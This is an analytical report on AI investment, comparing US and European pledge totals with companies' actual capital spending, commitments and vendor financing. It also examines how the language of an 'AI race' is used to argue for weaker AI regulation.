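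The last deduction is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what a company would otherwise have done. The BBC found that about a third of the 62 investments then on the White House list included plans at least partly under way before Trump took office. The carmaker Stellantis, for instance, had first promised in 2023 to reopen its factory in Belvidere, Illinois. Firstpost's *Trump boasts of $14 tn US investment* cites a July 2025 Reuters review that put the older commitments at $1.3 trillion, half of the $2.6 trillion from companies. That is far more than Bloomberg's $250 billion, probably because Reuters also counted routine spending.

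Goldman's analysts also compared the pledges with what stock analysts expected the companies to spend and found "near zero correlation", so a large pledge was no sign that stock analysts expected a company to spend much more. This finding is now old, and some of those expectations were probably too low, since Alphabet, for one, later raised its guidance. But a company's revised guidance to investors is better evidence of what it will spend than the pledge listed on a government web page.

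Bloomberg's $7 trillion is the face value of pledges that run for up to ten years, on a list from November 2025. Goldman's $134 billion is the extra activity that its analysts expected each year from a much shorter list in May. The two figures don't form a series, so the gap between them doesn't mean that $7 trillion of pledges turned out to be worth $134 billion.

### Apple, the Emirates and Stargate

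The faults are easier to see in single entries. The White House's *President Trump Has Secured Trillions of Dollars in New Investments* (2026) lists Apple's $600 billion as an investment in "manufacturing and workforce training". That figure combines the $500 billion Apple pledged in February 2025 with another $100 billion it pledged in August. The BBC found that the original $500 billion includes taxes and the salaries of people who already work for Apple, which Apple would pay even if it built nothing new. If the $600 billion still covers four years, at most about $256 billion of it is an increase over the yearly rate Apple pledged in 2021. Enrique Dans, who teaches technology policy at IE Business School in Madrid, told Czopek and Jacobson that the original pledge was "simply more of what (Apple) already does".

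The largest entry is $1.4 trillion from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), about 2.6 times the country's 2024 GDP of $537 billion. Meeting the pledge over the agreement's ten years would mean sending an average of $140 billion a year, or 26 per cent of 2024 GDP, to one foreign country.

A state with large savings can invest more than its income would suggest. Economists at the Peterson Institute for International Economics took such savings into account and still concluded that the UAE and Qatar would struggle to pay what they pledged and might need to borrow, according to the Daily Herald's *Top US trading partners pledged to invest $5 trillion in America*. Steptoe adds that a state fund could sell American government bonds and put the proceeds into an American project. The country would then bring less new money into the United States than its pledge suggests.

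Stargate is on the list at $500 billion, and its partners and suppliers have their own entries. Nvidia's entry was $500 billion in 2025 and had grown to $608 billion by October 2026, according to Mint. Nvidia's original figure seems to be the value of the AI servers it wants made in the United States, so it is closer to a sales target than an investment. MGX, one of Stargate's founders, is from Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). If Stargate used MGX's money to buy American-made Nvidia servers for a site in Texas, the same servers could count towards the entries for Stargate, Nvidia and the UAE.

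In 2024 President Biden said that the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, had attracted $640 billion of private investment. Economists told PolitiFact that this number, too, came from company announcements and not from money already spent.

### What investors spent

Government statistics on actual spending give much smaller numbers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, 2025* (2026) reports that foreign investors spent $232.2 billion to acquire, establish or expand American businesses in 2025, Trump's first year back in office, almost 50 per cent more than in 2024. However, $218.4 billion of that went on acquiring existing businesses, which does not in itself build a factory or a data centre. Foreign investors spent only $4.6 billion on new businesses and $9.2 billion on expansions. These last two figures should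 rise if the pledged projects go ahead, because little of the spending on a project that takes several years falls in the first year.

Most of the AI money comes from American companies, which these statistics leave out. A broader measure covers all business investment in buildings, equipment and intellectual property, whether the investor is foreign or American. News Made Clear's *Trump says $22 trillion is being invested. How much has been spent?* (2026) adds up the official quarterly figures and gets $7.94 trillion from January 2025 to September 2026. That total includes investment unrelated to AI, yet it is little more than a third of Trump's $22 trillion. At 2024's pace of about $4 trillion a year, businesses would have invested $7 trillion over the same period. The increase was roughly $900 billion before adjusting for inflation, and the pledges can account for only part of it.

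Spending on factory construction was running at $174.8 billion a year in May 2026, 22 per cent less than a year earlier, according to Dale. Trump had just said that more plants, including "AI plants", were under construction than ever before.

### European totals

European governments announce similar totals. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France and described it as the French equivalent of Stargate. The two pledges are roughly proportional to population, since France has about a fifth of America's population and a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion is $100 billion. However, Stargate's founders had not yet financed the $500 billion when Macron made the comparison.

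Most of the French total was private or foreign money. The UAE promised €30 to €50 billion for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised €20 billion. These two pledges make up 46 to 64 per cent of the total, depending on how much the UAE spends. A month later, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

The European Union announced its own plan, InvestAI, in the same week. It aims to "mobilise" €200 billion, which usually means combining public money with the private money it is supposed to attract. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of this through a separate initiative, and the European Commission promised to add €50 billion. The total includes a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training AI models. The private pledges could overlap with national totals, because a data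 centre in France might count towards both the French and the European figures.

In June 2026 France announced another €93 billion in pledged investment at Choose France, its annual summit for foreign investors. SoftBank pledged €45 to €75 billion of this, or between about half and about four fifths of the total. The French total therefore depends heavily on the plans of one company, which is also committed to very large projects in Ohio and Texas.

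During Trump's state visit in September 2025, British ministers announced £31 billion of investment from American technology companies, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Only about half of Microsoft's sum was capital spending. The rest, about a third of the £31 billion, was to pay for the company's operations in Britain.

None of these European totals records permits, construction or payments. The public part should be easier to trace, because governments have to publish budgets and award grants. To trace the private part, an official would have to check each site's planning permission, grid connection and owner's accounts, as Epoch AI does for the Stargate sites.

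### How often the projects get built

The best-known precedent is a factory in Wisconsin. In 2017, during Trump's first term, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn pledged to invest $10 billion there, as Boak (2025), in *Middle East investment promises balloon to $7 trillion*, recalls. Foxconn was going to make display screens and employ up to 13,000 people, and the state offered it nearly $3 billion in subsidies. In 2021 the two sides signed a new contract, for an investment of $672 million and 1,454 jobs. Foxconn had cut its pledge by 93 per cent. The state, in turn, cut the subsidy to at most $80 million. It could do this because the subsidy depended on what Foxconn built and how many people it hired. Local authorities had no such protection for the money they had already spent on land and roads. (Microsoft later bought part of the land for data centres.)

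Other pledges have made little progress. The French shipping company CMA CGM promised $20 billion for American shipping. The Cato Institute cites a New York Times report that only a fraction of the money has arrived and that the company has added one ship to its American fleet. CMA CGM had looked into ordering container ships from American yards, but they were too expensive, partly because of steel tariffs. Japan's first projects under its $550 billion agreement came to $36 billion, less than 7 per cent of the total, and the parties had not yet completed the transactions.

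Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is a more encouraging case. Czopek and Jacobson report that it spent at least $65 billion on factories near Phoenix over five years, with $6.6 billion in CHIPS Act support. Analysts therefore considered its pledge of another $100 billion the best supported of the big company entries. TSMC had a site, a subsidy contract and customers for its chips. Foxconn also had a site and a subsidy contract, so those are not enough if the company loses interest in the product.

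These cases cannot be used to calculate a completion rate, because journalists are more likely to write about a spectacular failure than about a warehouse that opened on time. Most of the pledges on the White House list also run until 2028 or later, so a small share of spending in the second year does not mean that they have failed. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI specialist at the University of Louisville, told PolitiFact that large investment announcements "often overpromise and underdeliver", but this is a judgement rather than a count. To calculate a rate, researchers would need an old list, drawn up before the outcomes were known, with a deadline for every project.

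AI data centres probably have a better chance of being built than most projects on such a list, because the companies want the computers for their own business and some have the cash to buy them. Data centres that depend on a single customer or on borrowed money are less certain.

### What each side gains

Announcing a large number helps the politician and has little downside for the company. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told the BBC that a firm can get "some current benefits" from an announcement without being held to the spending if the situation changes. He saw a strong incentive to make the number as large as possible. People often make the stronger claim that companies use pledges to get relief from tariffs or regulation. The strength of the evidence for this depends on who made the pledge and what they wanted.

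White House spokesman Kush Desai said that Trump had agreed with foreign governments to lower tariffs "in exchange for investment commitments and other concessions", and that he could raise them again if countries failed to deliver. Adnan Mazarei, one of the Peterson Institute economists, said the countries had made these agreements "under duress".

Governments under that kind of pressure have a reason to promise a lot in vague terms. Cato Institute quotes the trade expert Sam Lowe, who calls the tactic "strategic under-implementation", in which a government agrees to just enough to get its tariffs lowered and then quietly postpones whatever would hurt. The wording of the deals, which Steptoe compares, makes this fairly easy. The European Union only stated what European companies "are expected to invest", and it cannot order them to. South Korea set up a public fund but limited payments to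 $20 billion a year, and it can slow them further to protect its currency. Japan's agreement is firmer, with a process for choosing projects by January 2029.

The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, which removed some of the pressure to pledge investment. The White House list still grew from $9.7 trillion to $11.3 trillion by October. Trump had other tariffs he could use, and companies investing for their own purposes had no reason to stop announcing it.

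When Apple added $100 billion to its pledge in August 2025, Trump said at the same event that he would put a tariff of about 100 per cent on imported chips but exempt companies that were building in the United States. That gave every electronics company a reason to announce American projects, but it does not show that Apple enlarged its pledge to get the exemption, or that IBM pledged $150 billion for that reason. The financial analyst Gil Luria called IBM's pledge "more likely a gesture towards the U.S. administration", but he was inferring a motive from the size of the number, and IBM may have had commercial reasons as well.

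The evidence is weaker for regulation. Yampolskiy believes that AI and chip companies announce large sums partly to "secure favorable regulatory or funding environments", which is plausible but again an inference. The closest documented case is Trump's offer of emergency declarations at the Stargate launch, but that offer concerned electricity. Nobody has produced an agreement in which a company promised investment in return for weaker AI safety rules.

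Companies supplied $2.9 trillion of AI pledges to a list that the President quotes in his speeches. He would find it awkward to support a law that those companies say would make them invest less. The pledges may give the companies some influence even if they never asked for anything in return, and regardless of how much of the money they have spent.

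## What five technology companies have spent and signed for

Company accounts are more reliable than a list of pledges. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle file results with the US securities regulator every quarter, and auditors check the annual ones. The five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), which adds up figures from their filings. The latest quarter's spending was almost half the amount Stargate's partners announced for four years, although some of it went on things like warehouses and satellites.

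The same $230.4 billion was $31.8 billion more than the companies' operations brought in. Results for individual companies make that gap plausible. Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion and its capex was $51.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). For Meta, TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026) gives $32.8 billion from operations and $34.9 billion in capex. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left after capex, according to the Israeli news site Ynet (2026). Together these three had about $7 billion left, so Amazon and Oracle must have fallen short by a combined $39 billion or so. Amazon (2026) reported a shortfall of $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September.

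The companies are not necessarily in trouble. Alphabet still had $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and a $5.2 billion payment towards a European fine made its quarter look worse. But the five companies no longer pay for everything out of earnings. They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), and Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year.

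Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts spending in the same quarter by four of the companies, excluding Oracle, at just over $210 billion, up 84 per cent from a year earlier. That implies about $114 billion in the earlier quarter, more than PYMNTS found for all five. Fitzgerald must be using a broader definition of spending than PYMNTS, most likely one that includes equipment on finance leases, which accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. The difference is at least $8 billion in one quarter, or more than $30 billion a year at that rate.

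Published totals for 2025 range from about $360 billion to $410 billion, and finance leases probably explain much of the difference. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so a total built from annual reports covers a different twelve months from one built from calendar quarters. Some totals also use guidance from partway through the year. StatementDog's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025) records that Meta changed its 2025 guidance in October from $66 to $72 billion to $70 to $72 billion. Alphabet's guidance changed much more. Comparing a low total for 2025 with a high one for 2026 therefore exaggerates the growth in spending.

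### Does guidance hold up?

The guidance below comes from Fitzgerald. The last two columns combine his figures with those the companies reported. Amazon's spending to date is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' spending.

| Company | Guidance for 2026, January | Guidance for 2026, October | Spent January to September | Left for the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | about $179 billion | about $41 billion |
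| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $132 billion | $63–73 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $86 billion | $49–59 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $118 billion | $52 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | over $515 billion | $205–225 billion |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their spending guidance during the year. Alphabet and Meta had also raised theirs in 2025, Alphabet by as much as 24 per cent. A company's first forecast for a year has therefore been closer to a minimum than to an exaggeration. But this record covers only two years of a boom, and part of each increase may reflect higher chip prices rather than more compute.

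Forecasts can also be too high. Microsoft expected to spend about $50 billion in the September quarter and spent $45.2 billion. According to United Daily News's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Microsoft vice-president said that outside suppliers of cloud capacity had delivered late and that the company had not changed its overall plan. Microsoft then lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion. Meta could fall short for similar reasons, because it must spend at least 40 per cent more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach the bottom of its forecast range.

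Given these numbers, Meta may roughly meet its pledge to spend more than $600 billion in the United States by 2028, even though Zuckerberg seemed to improvise the figure at a White House dinner. If the pledge counts from 2025, Meta will have spent a little over $200 billion by the end of 2026. It would then need to spend almost $200 billion in each of the next two years, minus whatever it counts for wages, and nearly all of that would have to be spent in the United States. That is a steep increase, but a smaller one in percentage terms than Meta's increase in 2026.

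The companies expect to spend even more in 2027. Alphabet says its capex will "increase significantly" and Amazon says its capex will be "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely.

### What the money buys

In the third quarter, about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and network equipment, and 35 per cent on data centres. Epoch AI estimates a similar split for a typical gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Alphabet expects the servers to last six years and the data centres between seven and 40. It will therefore have to replace the equipment, which is the larger expense, well before the buildings wear out.

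Much of what Alphabet has bought is not yet running. Sean (2026) reports in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, a newsletter article based on the September filings, that Alphabet had $145 billion of assets still being built or assembled, mostly technical infrastructure. That is more than its capex for the first nine months of the year.

Capex also excludes some data centres. Meta owns a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Its partners will provide the other $33 billion, approximately, and Meta will pay rent when the sites open in 2028 and 2029. Some capex also has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion for 2026 covers robots and satellites as well as data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

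The most useful figures for AI governance would show how much of the equipment trains new models and how much serves customers, but none of the five companies publishes that split. The nearest substitute is the share of capex that goes to a cloud division, which rents computers to others. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65 per cent. Fitzgerald gives 73 per cent, which does not match his own figures. The AWS share still includes some training, because OpenAI and Anthropic are AWS customers and train models on some of the machines they rent.

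Alphabet's running costs offer another rough guide to the split between research and serving customers. In the third quarter it recorded an operating loss of $7.7 billion under "Alphabet-level activities", which it attributed mainly to AI research and development, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Google Cloud's costs in the same quarter, its revenue less its operating profit, were $19.6 billion. On these figures, research would account for a little over a quarter of the combined amount. The comparison is crude because the research figure presumably includes salaries, Google Cloud sells many services that aren't AI, and neither figure includes the cost of running AI features in Google's search engine. Still, it suggests that serving customers is the larger use at Alphabet.

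Meta has less of a cloud business to explain its spending. Meta (2026) attributed the growth in its 2026 capex to its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its core business, without saying how much each would get. Its executives have since said that Muse, its new AI product, takes a great deal of compute to run.

If most of the spending serves customers, total capital spending is weak evidence of a race to build more capable models. A company that buys chips because people are already paying to use its AI would buy them even if it had no rivals. But owners can use many of the same chips for training when customers need them less, so capacity built for customers still adds to what a developer could put into its next model.

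### Three trillion dollars of commitments

At the end of October 2026, Bloomberg calculated that the five companies had signed for more than $3 trillion in spending they had not yet paid. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) gives Bloomberg's breakdown as $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that in August The Wall Street Journal had found about $3 trillion in such commitments at nine companies, which had together spent about $600 billion on capital expenditure in the previous twelve months.

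Three of the five companies gave both figures in their September filings, which Sean has compared.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet commenced | How the company counts purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion | Includes open orders; uses the contractual maximum where price or volume can vary |
| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion | Only contracts it cannot cancel; uses the minimum where terms vary |
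| Amazon | $254 billion | $165 billion | Leaves out routine orders it can generally cancel; uses the minimum where terms vary |

Alphabet's purchase total is the largest partly because Alphabet counts purchases the most broadly. Totals can also differ for a single company. Meta's two figures add up to $810 billion, while Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), relaying Reuters, gives about $825 billion. The difference matches a further $14.7 billion that Meta may owe for cloud capacity, an amount that will shrink if the provider finds another buyer. Microsoft's September filing gives no total for purchases, so Bloomberg used the one from June.

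The $3 trillion also includes things that have little to do with AI. Meta's purchases include parts for consumer devices such as headsets, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include licences for films and other content. Some of the components Alphabet has ordered will go into AI chips it sells to other companies, so they will add to those companies' compute.

Bloomberg's total probably counts some servers twice. Much of Meta's $455 billion is for computing capacity it will rent from cloud companies, and Amazon named Meta, OpenAI and Oracle among the customers that had recently signed new AWS agreements. If Meta promises to rent servers from Amazon, and Amazon has promised to buy those servers from a manufacturer, the total includes both promises. The filings don't show how often this happens.

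Leases not yet commenced are harder to see in the accounts than ordinary debts. Suppose a company signs a lease in 2026 for a data centre that will be ready in 2028, at a rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years. Until the landlord hands over the building, the company's balance sheet shows neither an asset nor a debt, and the $15 billion appears only in a note to the accounts. At handover, the company records a debt of about $10.4 billion, assuming an interest rate of 5 per cent. The debt is less than $15 billion because accountants value a dollar due later at less than a dollar due now.

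According to the Romanian news site StartupCafe, Reuters found in the summer that the five companies had $1.09 trillion of such leases, nearly four times the $285 billion of lease debt on their balance sheets. If the notes give future rent without discounting it, as they usually do, the true ratio is lower, because the balance sheets show discounted values. Microsoft had the most, at $329 billion. Oracle's $260 billion was for data centres that it will take over between 2027 and 2029 and rent for 15 to 19 years, or roughly $14 billion to $17 billion a year. Amazon's figure also covered warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles.

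The leases have grown quickly since. Meta's totaled $183 billion in March, according to the note *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) in its filing for that quarter, and nearly twice as much by September. Some run for 30 years, and a building that suits the servers of 2028 may not suit those of 2040. BTW Media points out that Meta takes on this risk when it signs, along with the risk that the electricity supply is late.

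### When a supplier pays its customer

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for the best-known plan for vendor financing, in which the seller supplies part of the buyer's money. The letter was only a pledge that OpenAI would install at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems and that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use.

Suppose that Nvidia had paid $10 billion for each gigawatt and that OpenAI had spent all of it on computing from a cloud company.

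| Step | Payment | Figures in which the $10 billion appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares | Nvidia's investments; OpenAI's fundraising |
| 2 | OpenAI pays a cloud company $10 billion for computing | OpenAI's compute spending; the cloud company's revenue |
| 3 | The cloud company pays Nvidia $10 billion for chips | The cloud company's capex; Nvidia's revenue |

Six announced figures would each have risen by $10 billion, so an official who added them up would get $60 billion, although the world would have only $10 billion of new chips. Nvidia would have its money back and would own shares in OpenAI, so in effect it would have swapped chips for shares. In practice, the cloud company would usually buy the chips first, with borrowed money, and OpenAI would pay over several years.

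Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI never became a contract on those terms. In early 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. Lists of AI deals that still include the $100 billion overstate Nvidia's investment by $70 billion.

Chips that a customer buys with its supplier's investment are as real as any others, and a regulator should treat them the same way. But the purchase is weaker evidence of demand. A customer that spends its own earnings on chips must expect them to be profitable, whereas a supplier that provides the money may simply be supporting its own sales. If the customer fails, the supplier loses money on its shares in the customer as well as future orders.

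Vendor financing is spreading to richer companies. In October 2026 Meta began selling about $35 billion of new shares and convertible preferred shares, and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each indicated they might buy up to $5 billion of its ordinary shares. A combined $15 billion would equal about a tenth of Meta's capex for the year. Oracle told investors it planned to use supplier financing and customer prepayments to reduce its own upfront payments on projects.

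At the end of 2025 Alphabet had also guaranteed up to $5.7 billion for companies that were buying equipment to supply it with power, according to the note *Commitments and Contingencies* in its accounts for that year. If those companies fail to pay, Alphabet must, although it may receive some of the equipment. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which rents data centres from it, so Amazon's results depend on Anthropic's success both as a customer and as an investment. Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of gains on that investment.

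### Investors who want less, customers who want more

In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52 per cent expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies in general to raise capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, and the managers cut their technology holdings by the most in any month since 2006. Share prices had already reflected their doubts when Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12 per cent after its October results, although its capital spending was below analysts' forecasts.

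Yet Bank of America itself estimates that the large cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, or $163 billion more than their operations will generate. The survey and the estimate can both be right, because one company could cut its plans while the others raise theirs by more.

Reported demand is strong. In the third quarter AWS's sales grew by 39 per cent, Microsoft's Azure cloud business by 48 per cent and Google Cloud by 103 per cent. Google Cloud also has $561 billion of signed business still to deliver, and expects more than 55 per cent of it to become revenue within two years, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). That would bring in about $154 billion a year, compared with Google Cloud's current annual revenue rate of $123 billion. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies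 between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

These figures don't settle the argument, because much depends on who the customers are. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst quoted by ServerNews, thinks Alphabet now earns more from selling AI capacity to its competitors than from using it. Some of those competitors spend more than they earn and rely on investors for the rest, as OpenAI does to pay for its contract with Oracle. If investors stopped funding them, some of the signed contracts could fall through. The executives PYMNTS surveyed work mostly for ordinary large companies and could not say whether AI developers will be able to pay.

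Investors also worry both that the companies are overspending and that they will fall behind rivals by spending too little, according to the Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on the morning of its October results, partly to counter the impression that it had fallen behind. The announcement is better evidence of competition over capabilities than Google's capex figure, because it concerns a model rather than the number of servers.

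Some of these commitments would be much easier to escape than others. Amazon has contracts to buy $63.9 billion of property and equipment in 2027, which is less than a third of its capex for 2026. It could cut its spending a great deal without breaking those contracts, by cancelling routine orders and not placing new ones. Meta has less freedom because it owes $121 billion in 2027 under contracts that it cannot cancel, although part of that is rent for cloud services and not capex. Alphabet has $213 billion of purchases due within twelve months, more than its whole capex for 2026, but that figure includes orders that it may be able to withdraw.

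Energy contracts are among the hardest to leave. Alphabet's run for up to 26 years, and most require it to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses none, with substantial fees for ending a contract early. A company with too much capacity can still try to resell it, and generally owes nothing to a supplier that fails to deliver. Delays may therefore give buyers a chance to renegotiate, as Oracle's notice over Project Jupiter suggests.

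Oracle has told investors that its capex will peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029. Its leases will last well into the 2040s.

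## How the language of an AI race is used in American and European policy

Companies explain their data-centre spending to investors mostly in terms of customers and revenue, while politicians more often describe it as part of a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished three dangers. Race rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments suspicious of each other and makes caution look like weakness. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and can raise the risk of conflict. If one state or company wins, it may hold a great deal of power over everybody else.

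### Arms races and other rivalries

Strictly, an arms race is a build-up of weapons by hostile states, each responding to what the other builds. Some military work on AI may fit that description. But *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, describes AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a battleship. The competition to develop it is therefore much broader than an arms race. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, listed separate contests for researchers, business applications, emerging markets and military uses.

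Much of the rivalry behind the spending figures is commercial. Google and OpenAI compete for customers, and if Google falls behind OpenAI, the United States loses nothing. Governments also compete peacefully for factories, tax revenue and skilled people. Describing all of this as one race makes a rule that costs one American company some money appear to set back the whole country.

Even critics of the AI race use the term loosely. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's €20 billion for AI gigafactories and a $52 billion plan by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. But Alibaba rents out computing power, as Amazon does, and would need servers for that business even without any military demand.

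The language of an AI race is also older than the investment boom, though the boom has given people who use it very large numbers to cite. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China set itself the goal of leading by 2030. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned that the perception of a race could itself push countries to deploy unsafe systems. Companies were already using the argument by then. For a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg prepared notes warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Democrats have made the argument too. President Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the development of AI.

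### American decisions, from Stargate to the "brakes"

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Stargate launch followed on 21 January, and on 23 January Trump signed his own order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". According to Abiri, Trump dismissed the old safeguards as "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

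Trump had already revoked the AI safety rules when he announced the $500 billion Stargate investment, and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier. OpenAI claimed at the launch that Stargate would secure American leadership in AI, but any link between the investment and the repeal is an inference, and the timing makes it less likely.

In March 2025, AI companies told the US government what they wanted from its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws could hinder American competitiveness and undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic also wrote of China's advance, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Companies can therefore use the same fear of China to argue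 for more testing as well as for fewer rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, since a compromise had just collapsed and Cruz voted for the removal. Still, the race argument was not enough to get the moratorium through a Republican-controlled Congress. Many Republican governors wanted to keep their states' laws, especially those that protect children, and warnings about China did not address that concern.

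Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." On that view, data-centre investment is a way to win, and a state law that discourages it is a national problem. The plan accordingly directs federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds. It also calls for testing frontier models for national security risks, so it does not treat all oversight as a handicap.

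Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws made the clearest use of an investment figure. In it, Trump credited his removal of federal rules with "trillions of dollars of investments across the country". He then wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries and concluded, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The order set up a task force in the Department of Justice to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. It could not override those laws itself, because that requires Congress or a court.

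This argument uses the investment as proof that removing rules works and the race as a reason to remove more of them. The proof is weak, because the trillions must consist largely of pledges. The order also gives no evidence that companies invested because rules had been removed, and they had begun to raise their spending while Biden's order was in force.

In September 2026 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His stated reason is the race, and it does not depend on any investment figure. Three days later he signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with six technology companies, so he seems to object mainly to binding rules.

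### Europe tries to catch up

European leaders describe Europe as behind in the race. "We are not in the race today," President Emmanuel Macron told Ataman and Quest shortly before he hosted an international AI summit in Paris (*Europe 'not in the AI race today,' French President Macron says*, 2025). Europe then had 3 to 5 per cent of the world's computing power. Macron wanted it to have 20 per cent of the world's data centres, and he saw financing as the weak point.

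Britain hosted the first of these summits in 2023 to discuss AI safety, but in Paris the emphasis moved to investment. Macron promised a "Notre Dame strategy", named after the cathedral that France rebuilt in five years with simplified rules and a fixed timetable. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital policy, agreed that the EU should simplify its regulations. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the audience that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

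The €109 billion that Macron announced for the summit consisted of pledges, many of them from abroad, but it was soon reported as money already invested. *France seeks AI boom, urges EU investment in the sector* (2025), an article from the summit's second day, states that France's private sector "has invested nearly $113 billion".

That same week, the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement. Vance's speech and the talk of competitiveness may have made the decision easier, but governments had failed to agree on the proposal for more than two years.

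The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, made the larger change by postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. The deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

Late technical standards are a good explanation for the delay, and they have nothing to do with a race. Companies were meant to show that they complied by following these standards, but the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Without standards, a company that sells recruitment software has to guess what regulators will accept, and may pay for the same work twice. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it tied the new dates to the arrival of the standards. Compliance costs were already a worry by then. Abiri cites an April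 2025 consultation in which the Commission asked how to reduce the burden of the AI Act, particularly on smaller companies.

The late standards do not fully explain the postponement, because the EU could have published temporary guidance instead. Pressure to be competitive probably made postponement more attractive. But the high-risk duties concern how people use AI and have little effect on how fast a laboratory can train a large model. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had started in August 2025, and the Commission's proposal left those in place. The delay was therefore poorly suited to winning a race for frontier models. Legislators also used the Omnibus to add bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

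Macron has since repeated his appeal several times. In November 2025 he called for simpler regulation, big investments and more protection from American and Chinese technology companies, according to Anadolu Agency's *Macron calls for 'massive' acceleration of AI adoption in France, Europe* (2025). A year later he said Europe could be in the race. ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026) reports that he wants to raise about €50 billion over five years to keep the French developer Mistral at the frontier, with one gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028. OpenAI's campus in Abilene already has about that much capacity.

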